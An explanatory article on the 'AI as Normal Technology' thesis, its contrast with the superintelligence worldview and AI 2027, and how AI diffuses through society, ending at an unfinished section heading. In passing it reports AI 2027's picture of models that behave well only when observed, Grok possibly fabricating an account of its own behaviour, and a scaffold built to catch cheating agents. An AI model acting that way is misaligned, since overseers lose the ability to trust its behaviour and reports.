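# AI as normal technology: its core claims and how it differs from the superintelligence worldview

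## The 2025 essay and the view it opposes

"AI as normal technology" is the thesis that people should understand and govern artificial intelligence (AI) much as they have earlier powerful technologies, such as electricity and the internet. Its main rival is the superintelligence worldview, which holds that AI will likely become an autonomous agent far more capable than humans, and that its goals will then determine the outcome. The name comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April 2025. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor was a doctoral candidate at Princeton. The institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, published the essay in a project on AI and democratic freedoms.

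The thesis can hold even if AI is powerful. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) compared the scale of AI to that of the industrial revolution and added, "We're not AI skeptics." He disagrees with the superintelligence worldview about how impressive systems come to change the world.

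### What the essay sets out to do

The essay is about 15,000 words long and has four parts. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan phrased the parts as questions: how soon AI's transformative effects will unfold, what role labour will have in a world with advanced AI, how well prepared people are for catastrophic risks, and what policymakers should do.

Part I gives a timescale of decades for AI's effects. New AI methods, the products that use them and the adoption of those products each move at their own speed, so a sudden advance in methods does not bring an equally sudden advance in products or adoption. Part II describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but people and organisations still hold control, and a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. Part III covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (an AI system pursuing something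 other than what people intended). Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who see AI as normal technology will choose quite different remedies from those who see it as humanlike. In Part IV, on policy, they recommend reducing uncertainty and building resilience, roughly a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

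In a note to readers, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology" describes its goal as an unusual one, "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition." It does not answer the superintelligence literature point by point. It describes what it considers the median outcome without attaching probabilities, though it tries to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like normal technology. It does not claim to foresee what follows the world described in Part II, just as a thoughtful person at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have imagined an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

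A median forecast is compatible with a sizeable chance of something much worse, and policy on catastrophic risk depends heavily on how large that chance is. Two readers could both accept the median forecast and still disagree about whether governments should restrict AI development, because one puts the chance of disaster at one in ten and the other at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor's case on policy therefore also requires that resilience be a good choice across a range of futures and that drastic intervention be a bad one.

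### The superintelligence picture

In rough outline, the superintelligence worldview is that developers will keep raising the capabilities of AI systems until the systems can do AI research themselves. Each generation would then build a better successor, faster than human researchers could, eventually producing an agent far more capable than any person. Nobody could reliably stop this agent from achieving its goals, so the outcome would depend on whether those goals suit people. The future may be splendid if they do, but people may lose control permanently if they do not.

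Both optimists and pessimists hold versions of this view, and some of them run AI companies. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gave a 60 percent chance that self-improving AI would arrive by 2028. People outside the industry use the vocabulary too. According to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, President Trump proposed renaming "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, and told world leaders that whoever wins it wins.

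*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent scenario based on the opposing view, came out twelve days before the essay. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that bets on using AI to speed up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They aimed for predictive accuracy, so the scenario contains many dates and numbers.

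The central number is a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI's help yields what 1.5 weeks would yield without it. The multiplier counts only improvements in algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues take to be about half of AI progress (the rest comes from more computing power). It includes the time experiments take to run. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and about 3 in January 2027. According to a summary of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum, it is 10 by the middle of that year, and a superhuman AI researcher follows. During 2027, the systems go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks.

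In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the company OpenBrain cannot be sure what goals its models have. It can write down the rules it wants a model to follow and train the model on them, but it cannot check whether the model is lastingly committed to those rules or only behaves well when observed. The story has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", and the second is more hopeful.

Two details limit how far events can count against the scenario. First, a November 2025 note explained that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, a term the next part examines), with median estimates somewhat later. The original text also allowed for the 2027 developments to run up to about five times slower or faster, so an uneventful 2027 would weaken the forecast but not refute it. Second, the scenario allows for slow adoption. Its first AI assistants struggle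 to find wide use in 2025, and Pentagon procurement delays military integration in late 2026. The rapid progress happens inside one company, where AI improves AI and few outside institutions stand in the way. Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence that ordinary firms are slow to take up AI, but that does not settle the matter. They also need to explain why progress inside the laboratory would not overwhelm the obstacles outside it.

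### Basic terms

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability, which is what an AI system can do under test conditions, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. This distinction lets them split the fear of losing control into two steps. Rising capability may give AI systems more power, and powerful systems may then act against human interests. Kapoor and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, so in their analysis people can intervene only at these two steps.

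*Alignment*, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, addresses the second step. People who hold the superintelligence view rely on alignment because they doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power. Kapoor and Narayanan are sceptical about alignment and hope instead to intervene at the first step, by keeping systems from gaining power.

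A *general-purpose technology* is one that spreads across the whole economy and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is already a large claim about its importance. Most people on the superintelligence side would accept that claim but say it leaves out what matters most about AI.

*AGI* has no agreed definition. In his keynote, Narayanan sorted the usual definitions into two groups: AI with humanlike cognition, and AI that can perform a range of economically valuable tasks. He treats these as separate dimensions of progress, alongside self-improvement and superintelligence, and holds that none of the four implies any other. He compares the situation to that of explorers bound for Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands until they get close enough to need to tell them apart. He accepts one reading of the claim that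 AGI is already here, since he thinks existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades with no further improvement. Separating the four dimensions is useful, but self-improvement could make superintelligence much more likely without logically implying it, and the opposing argument requires only that greater likelihood.

*Recursive self-improvement*, or RSI, means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The term covers everything from modest automation to replacing human researchers. In the modest version, as Narayanan describes it, a model suggests many small changes to its own design or training data, tests them automatically and keeps whatever works. He regards this as a glorified version of the automated tuning that engineers have used for years. In the most extreme version, AI replaces the creativity of the entire worldwide research community,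 hundreds of thousands of people. A company could announce RSI after achieving only the modest version and let its audience believe it had achieved the extreme one.

*Technological determinism* is the view that a technology's own properties determine its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this view, and later used the term for the opposing camp. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, define it as the belief that superintelligence will transform society unilaterally by overcoming every downstream obstacle. It is debatable whether the label is fair to *AI 2027*, because its scenario can end in either a race or a slowdown. Human choices therefore affect the outcome, at least until the systems surpass their makers, so the label fits the last stage of the scenario better than the earlier ones.

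### What followed

The essay's reception surprised Narayanan and Kapoor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that the essay had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done. Until then they were best known for *AI Snake Oil*, a book and newsletter about AI's present and near-term effects. When they published the guide on 9 September 2025, they renamed the newsletter after the essay and announced a book on the same framework, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027.

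The guide also summarizes the thesis: a long causal chain connects gains in capability to effects on society; benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it; and this gives individuals, firms and governments many points at which to act. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim, close to a tautology for many readers, and count anyone who shares the causal picture as a subscriber to the thesis. That seems too broad, since Kokotajlo could agree that effects follow deployment and still expect the chain to be short. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim in the same summary, that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

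They also point to Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026. They found its technical predictions eerily accurate and its social ones mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast discussion. They take this as support for the view that nobody can predict a technology's effects from the technology itself. The record is a little more mixed, since the successes that Kokotajlo and colleagues list for the forecast include a political event, sweeping export controls on AI chips.

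In May 2026 Thompson agreed that the economic evidence fitted a normal technology, with average growth and unemployment under 5 percent. But he thought AI's dangers were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied within weeks that their economic and safety claims rest on different arguments. Their economic forecast depends on how slowly organisations change. Their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change. Evidence of slow economic change therefore does not support the essay's position on safety.

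Narayanan gave his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on 9 July 2026. He argued that the framework is correct and useful, and that jobs will change radically, but no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He said the framework holds unless and until a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement (RSI), makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones, though he gave reasons not to worry much about RSI. The guide from ten months earlier had been firmer, extending the thesis even to hypothetical self-improvement.

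The argument reached a general audience on 9 October 2026 through *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan on *The New York Times*'s *The Ezra Klein Show*. Klein framed the dispute as whether AI is an alien mind, perhaps a new species, or something close enough to past revolutions that people already have a road map for it.

A month later, on 10 November, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani founded STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a non-profit research organisation. Kapoor and colleagues explain its position with a chart that scores people on how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Technological determinists score high only on the first, while another group scores high only on the second, treating existing professions and rules as fixed and expecting AI to fit around them. STABL places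 itself where both scores are high. Its founders give the example of medicine, where a determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. The founders agree with the sceptic about the trials, but ask how to make drug testing faster.

The first item on the new lab's research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the founders' first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. The founders plan to repeat the exercise regularly with newer models.

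## What "normal" means in the claim

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They describe today's AI as a tool, and say that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence does not help anyone understand its effects on society, though they leave open whether it helps individual users to think of a chatbot as an intern or a tutor. They predict that this description will hold for the foreseeable future, and that AI's largest effects will take decades. Their prescription is that people should keep control of AI, which they can do without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

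### Three claims that can come apart

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. The *AI 2027* team comes close to accepting only the description. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, both teams agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, faster and cheaper. But the three *AI 2027* signatories gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. They expect most means of control to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so they think the prediction is wrong and the prescription unsafe.

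In the Prospect article *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman is sympathetic to the thesis but thinks existing systems are already abnormal. For about 24 hours in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, answered most questions with debunked claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users asked about the weather. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci blamed hidden instructions that accompany each query, but she was relying on Grok's own account, which may have been fabricated. When Zuckerman learned to program more than 40 years ago, programmers could assume that the mistakes were human and the machine was logical. A reader who agreed with him, and with Thompson about the need for extraordinary government action, would accept the economic part of the prediction and little else.

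The prescription could also be right on its own. Even if AI is already a new kind of agent and will transform the world within ten years, governments might be unable to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that rivals can match the leading models within months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. If they are right, strengthening the defences of hospitals and power grids could be the best policy available, even for a government that rejects their other claims.

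### What the word does not mean

Narayanan and Kapoor have worked hard to rule out meanings of "normal" they did not intend. The most common misreading is that it means mundane. Narayanan told the audience of *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI is not like a hammer or a toothbrush. Yet at a book talk with Kapoor, a librarian at the Internet Archive introduced the thesis as "plain old, boring, normal technology".

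A normal technology can still have unpredictable effects. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that cars and social media changed society in ways nobody could have predicted from the technology. They see the same happening with chatbots. AI companions and "AI psychosis", which they link to chatbots' habit of flattering users, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened by September 2025. Because they expect surprises, they want institutions that can react quickly.

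A normal technology can do serious harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions inequality as a likely harm. Thompson lists others that have been normal for new technologies, including financial bubbles, monopolies such as Standard Oil, the loss of farm jobs to the internal combustion engine, and years of dangerous work in meatpacking and coal mining before adequate regulation. Much of what people fear from AI would fit on that list.

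Calling AI "normal" does not mean that its capabilities will stay limited, although Narayanan and Kapoor reject superintelligence as an incoherent idea. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users. They found this strange because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how many people agree with them. In the joint statement, they accept that by 2027 or 2028 AI may match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark that the leading companies were citing when they wrote it. They also think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work.

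Narayanan and Kapoor left the "a" out of the title "AI as Normal Technology" because their view covers everything people call AI, and similar technologies that go by other names, not just one technology such as large language models. They say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, since "normal" may have led readers to think they expected AI's effects to be predictable. They kept the word mainly to reject the superintelligence worldview's treatment of AI as an exception, since the shorter title would not have told readers that they were offering an alternative.

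### Is the thesis a tautology?

If "normal" adds so little, the thesis may seem nearly tautological, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They think the thesis is still worth stating because the superintelligence worldview contradicts it. They add that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

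Narayanan and Kapoor use "tautology" to mean a claim that looks obvious once someone accepts its premises. In the strict sense, a tautology is true whatever happens, so two contradictory claims cannot both be tautologies. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, makes a similar point about jobs: it is nearly tautological that AI will leave no jobs for humans if it can do everything they can, only better, and that it will leave some if it can't. The dispute is over the premise. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the crucial premise is that better AI cannot quickly remove the obstacles outside the AI itself. This could turn out to be false, so their thesis does rule out some outcomes.

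In their joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They do not think strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory, because they expect it to require long experience in the real world. Their framework could survive if strong AGI arrived slowly through such experience. They also expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

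The joint statement's deadline partly answers an earlier complaint. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and the rest of the *AI 2027* team reported that they could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by any particular date. They had to guess that the essay meant 50 to 100 years, based on its comparison with the gap between industrialization and electrification. The joint statement still gives no probability. Neither does Narayanan's later proviso about a discontinuity, and a forecast that holds only if there is no discontinuity is not very informative unless the forecaster also says how likely one is.

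Both teams made a forecast that already looks wrong. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by late 2026 it had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their thesis does not depend on how fast AI capabilities improve. That is consistent with what they said about GPT-5, but it also means that the most striking news about AI provides little evidence for or against their thesis.

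The thesis is also hard to test because it is, in Narayanan and Kapoor's words, "as much a prescription as a prediction." They say that human choices could produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. In his keynote, Narayanan said that companies owned and run by AI systems would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic governance even if the AI were well aligned, and that people should use policy and politics to prevent them. If such companies spread anyway, a critic could reasonably say that Narayanan had wrongly expected people to stay in charge, and a defender could reasonably say that people had ignored good advice. The thesis can't be proved wrong if its defenders are allowed to switch from the prediction to the prescription whenever events go badly.

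Still, events can show that a prescription is bad. A prescription to keep control of AI is useless if people cannot follow it. The most damaging evidence would be a serious attempt at control that failed, or heavy spending on resilience followed by an attack that restrictions would have prevented. If nobody tried, the outcome would be much weaker evidence about the prescription. That is a real possibility, since Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming and blame decades of accumulating veto points and procedure.

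### Electricity, social media, bombs and pathogens

Narayanan and Kapoor count social media, like electricity, among the ordinary powerful technologies, even though it spread within years and had unpredictable, harmful effects. So a technology can be "normal" in their sense even if it reaches users quickly and causes harm.

They class nuclear weapons as "abnormal", in quotation marks. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention says that limiting their spread took a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It is not obvious which feature makes the bomb abnormal. It has no goals of its own, and its effects come from people's decisions to use it, which institutions have shaped since 1945. On the guide's causal account, then, nuclear weapons look fairly normal. They do differ from electricity in that little had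 to happen between invention and effect. The United States used the bomb three weeks after first testing one, without factories having to reorganize first, as they did for electricity.

The other difference is in how governments treat them, for which Kapoor and Narayanan offer a rough criterion. They place government interventions on a spectrum from ordinary to extraordinary. The more of these three features an intervention has, the more extraordinary it is and the stronger the justification it needs: acting on harm that is anticipated but not yet demonstrated, restricting people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

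This gives the prescription some content, since treating AI as normal means staying towards the ordinary end of the spectrum. It also risks circularity. If a normal technology is one that does not warrant extraordinary intervention, then calling AI normal cannot be a reason against such intervention. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore need some independent fact about AI. Their main one is that AI has no bottleneck like uranium, so controls would not fully stop it from spreading. That is a good argument that nonproliferation would fail, but it does not show that AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons. A technology could be just as dangerous and harder to contain, which would be worse than the nuclear case. To rule this out, they also need their claim that defenders can keep up with attackers.

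Engineered pathogens are the hardest case for that claim, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Critics argue that a world in which anyone with a computer could design a weapon of mass destruction would not be normal in any useful sense. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI may remove some barriers to information, but an attacker still needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill learned by doing. They would therefore keep treating AI as a normal technology and have governments put special controls on the biology, by screening orders for synthetic biology, tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps.

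Yet these controls are not entirely ordinary by the criterion in "AI as Normal Technology". Screening every order acts on anticipated harm and burdens laboratories and suppliers that have done nothing wrong. It still sits lower on the spectrum than licensing AI models, because it is milder and legislatures could introduce it by the usual process, but the difference is one of degree. Someone who thinks the biological controls will fail could reasonably accept the same criterion and want restrictions on AI too.

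The advice to treat AI like earlier technologies also does not point to a single policy, because governments have often responded to ordinary technologies in extraordinary ways, sometimes foolishly and sometimes perhaps not. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance. They also describe how the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, before court rulings and executive action rolled the restrictions back. They see encryption, which later became the basis of online banking and commerce, as an example of the harm done by overreaction.

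### Disputes over the name

Some readers accept much of the thesis but think its name is a misnomer. "Normal technology" suggests smartphones and autocorrect, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over most cognitive tasks in the long run. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, but there is no precedent for where they go when machines take over that work too. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they are describing the relationship between technology and society, which can follow familiar patterns even when the technology is strange. This answers the charge of inconsistency but does less to justify the title, which they had to explain at length five months after publishing it.

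A related objection is that slow adoption is a fact about institutions. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt anything would take ten years to adopt a superintelligence, so its slowness is no evidence about what it is adopting. Gradual change can also lead to an unprecedented result. The reply is again that the thesis concerns technology and society together, so institutions are relevant evidence. This reply defends the prediction about the economy, but not the description of AI as a tool or the claim that people will be able to control it. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, avoids the problem by arguing only that people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, which leaves open what they are adopting.

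The AI Futures Project team rejects even that. They call AI "profoundly abnormal" partly because doctors and programmers started using chatbots without waiting for their employers to decide. In their view, AI is so general, and in some ways so similar to a person, that a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal. If so, the nature of the technology affects how quickly people adopt it, and the two questions are not as separate as the previous objection suggests.

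In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Audrey Watters (2026), a critic of educational technology, dismisses predictions of superintelligence but also objects to the word "normal". She thinks it implies that technology always moves towards progress and that people must accept it. She asks whether AI has started to work as advertised since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil*, or whether society has merely got used to the fraud. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that scientists and engineers present themselves as independent agents of progress while serving the interests of owners and government agencies.

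Watters's criticism is partly mistaken. She takes "normal" to mean mundane, and she accuses the thesis of an inevitability that Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject. Nor does the label have to work as she fears. *AI is Manna for Writing Studies* recommends viewing AI as normal technology to connect it to questions that writing teachers already ask, and expressly not to normalize it. But her criticism has some basis. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI is not going away and will not become a niche that most people can ignore, as they think cryptocurrency has. In the joint statement, they call the spread of AI through the economy generally good. They offer people many choices about how to adopt AI and say much less about refusing it.

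The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing the work for Jotwell in June 2026, expects a useful misreading of the label, a "constructive misinterpretation" in which groups with little in common unite behind the same phrase: scholars of racial bias in AI, academics who refuse to use it on campus, and state legislators who want to keep their power to regulate it. He describes the label as "a rhetorical shrink ray" for grand claims and a reminder that ordinary politics and lawmaking still apply. Ohm belongs to this coalition but doesn't share all its founders' views. He thinks they rely too much on resilience and give too little attention to the few investors and companies who will profit from AI.

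People who disagree about what "AI as normal technology" means still unite behind the phrase, so one could object that it has become a slogan. Narayanan insists in his keynote that it is not one. Whether the disagreement matters depends on how people use the phrase. A coalition against federal preemption of state AI laws can work together without agreeing on how fast technologies spread. But an endorsement from someone who takes "normal" to mean "overhyped" doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how AI affects society.

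Ohm's most important claim is that calling AI normal puts the burden of proof on those who say it will be unlike any previous technology. theahura replies that this was once fair but no longer is, because AI has acquired so many human abilities that sceptics should now have to explain why it would stop. Sinha warns that terms for AI distort how people understand it and can derail policy. President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", would presumably shift the burden the other way. Many past predictions that a technology would change everything have failed, which is a reason to start out sceptical. How much evidence should overcome that scepticism depends on the decision. A company planning its hiring can wait for proof that AI is exceptional, but a government preparing for an engineered pandemic may have to act on much weaker evidence.

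## Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from AI research to social change into stages, each with its own speed limits, to locate the obstacles between a better model and its effects on society.

### Definitions

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *invention* means developing new AI methods, such as large language models (the systems behind chatbots), that improve what AI can do. *Innovation* means developing products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. *Adoption* is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the broader social process through which adoption rises. A very disruptive technology may not diffuse fully until firms, social norms and laws change.

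Narayanan and Kapoor call a more capable AI model an invention, though in everyday usage people call any new model an innovation. The model by itself changes nothing for a law firm. A start-up that builds a contract-checking tool on a two-year-old model is innovating without any new invention. A law firm that buys the tool has adopted it, even if most of its lawyers never open it.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor divide both halves of this path in two. They separate models from products, and individual users' learning from the structural, organisational or legal changes that often require collective action. Narayanan's keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, names the four stages methods, products, early adoption and adaptation, the last two of which make up diffusion. Separating early adoption from adaptation matters for forecasting, because users' habits change slowly but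 fairly predictably, while nobody can say when an institution will reform. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the enormous cost of not modernising it.

In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan gives each stage an example from programming, a way to measure it and a set of speed limits:

| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
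|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps professionals | The "last mile" of product work; systems that are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

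People often use a measure from one stage as evidence about another. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the US bar exam, and many concluded that AI would soon practise law. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the exam tests subject knowledge, which language models retrieve easily, but few of the skills that lawyers use with clients. The score was evidence about methods, but to learn whether a product is useful, they argue, someone has to build it and try it with professionals in realistic conditions. The benefits in such trials have generally been modest.

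### Coding agents, stage by stage

A coding agent is a product in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code with some independence. Narayanan uses coding agents as his main example because software developers adopted them unusually early.

The underlying models have improved rapidly, but Narayanan and Kapoor see several things that could slow progress in methods. Researchers tend to focus on popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, yet the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has dominated for most of a decade. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Hardware, cost and growing secrecy among companies may also slow methods. Data may too, because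 AI has already learned from the internet and now has to learn by doing. These are the least convincing of the proposed limits, given how much AI achieved in mathematics in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on them, since they say it holds even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

Better methods reduce the work of building products but do not always remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in methods as a "ladder of generality", on which each rung lets a programmer get a computer to do a new task with less effort. (Paul Ohm's review in Jotwell applies the ladder to innovation and diffusion, which misses the intended contrast between methods and products.) Language models made it almost trivial to build a translation app, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that social media companies still need around a million lines of other code to run their services, even though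 general machine-learning models choose what users see. That example is weaker now that coding agents have made it easy to write so much code. Better examples of the work that remains are connecting a model to a company's existing systems and capturing knowledge that its staff never wrote down.

When AI agents build a product, some of the human work can move into writing the prompt and the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it act. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92 in fees. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. The scaffold gave the agents specialised roles and included a separate agent to catch cheating. Google did not report how much human effort went into the prompt and the scaffold. It also released neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders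 could not check whether the agents had copied from the many student operating systems online. Rabanser and colleagues still count the result as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

During early adoption, developers learned which ways of working were safe. At first many tried "vibe coding", in which the user tells the agent what to build and does not review the code. Professional developers have largely moved to what they call agentic engineering, in which they supervise the agent and are responsible for what it produces. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (June 2026) that supervision takes a surprising amount of time. Simon Willison, a prominent developer, says it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m.

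They also cite SWE-chat, a dataset of sessions that open-source developers agreed to log. Developers kept only 44 percent of the code that agents produced in the versions they saved, and vibe-coded changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes made by people alone. The developers volunteered, so they may not be typical. Still, the figures explain why a team needs time to learn which work it can hand over to agents. The agents themselves may learn little from doing the work. In a 2025 essay on AGI, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that a model that works out how to use a new software library doesn't retain what it learned unless the model's developer retrains it, so the next user has to supply the same help.

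Narayanan says adaptation takes decades and has not really started, even in software. He speculates that agents may one day write ten-million-line programs without many bugs and security holes. Billions of people would then have less reason to share one product, and companies might build software tailored to each team, perhaps without buying from software companies at all. Contracts, training and hiring would have to change too.

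Labour-market evidence on this last stage is mixed so far. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of over 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent had done so because of AI already in use. New York State added an AI checkbox to its layoff notices in March 2025. By late May 2026 one company, Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers, though companies may be under-reporting. Economists at the Federal Reserve, however, estimate that employment of software engineers has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it would have without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the method misses self-employment and so may exaggerate the slowdown. Still, 3 points a year adds up to roughly 15 percent over five years. If the estimate is right, AI was reducing hiring before the industry had begun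 to reorganise, so it can significantly affect work before the slowest stage.

### Deployment is not diffusion

When companies release a new capability, hundreds of millions of people can have access to it within days. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment and distinguish it from diffusion, which also depends on how many people use the capability, for how long and for what. They argue that much of the talk about rapid adoption confuses the two.

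Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking example is OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these models came to ChatGPT, less than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. They say that, as enthusiasts themselves, they found the number hard to grasp and rather depressing.

The figure supports the distinction, but it is weaker evidence that diffusion has to be slow. It does not separate free users from paying ones, who may have had easier access. Use of thinking models also rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with an automatic switch that chose the model for the user. OpenAI removed much of the obstacle by redesigning a product, without waiting for people to change their habits. That fits the four-stage model, which puts products before adoption, but it also means that low use can rise quickly when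 it is caused by a poorly designed menu.

Medicine shows why adoption figures should distinguish between kinds of use. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors use AI, but that includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12 percent reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even this use reasonable, because an unreliable system can still catch errors. Anyone who took the majority figure to mean that most doctors let AI make diagnoses would badly misjudge both the benefits and the risks.

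The same problem affects comparisons with earlier technologies. One study found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of its first mass-market release. Personal computers had reached 20 percent after three years. But most people used AI so seldom that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. PCs were also expensive, whereas anyone with a phone could try a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, depending on the measure, AI adoption may well have been slower than PC adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post written in reply, objects that they rely on "somewhat twisted choices of relative measure". The objection has some merit, since they give no matching count of hours for PCs. Hours of use are the better measure for productivity, but the number of people reached may matter more for other effects, such as people forming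 attachments to chatbots.

Narayanan and Kapoor used to dismiss the sense that AI is arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they have changed their minds. The internet was deployed gradually in the 1990s, so people had time to learn about it at work or at a friend's house while they waited for prices to fall. Now each new AI capability reaches everyone at once, and people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant deployment has made diffusion slightly faster and made it feel dramatically faster.

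### How much faster coding speeds up software work

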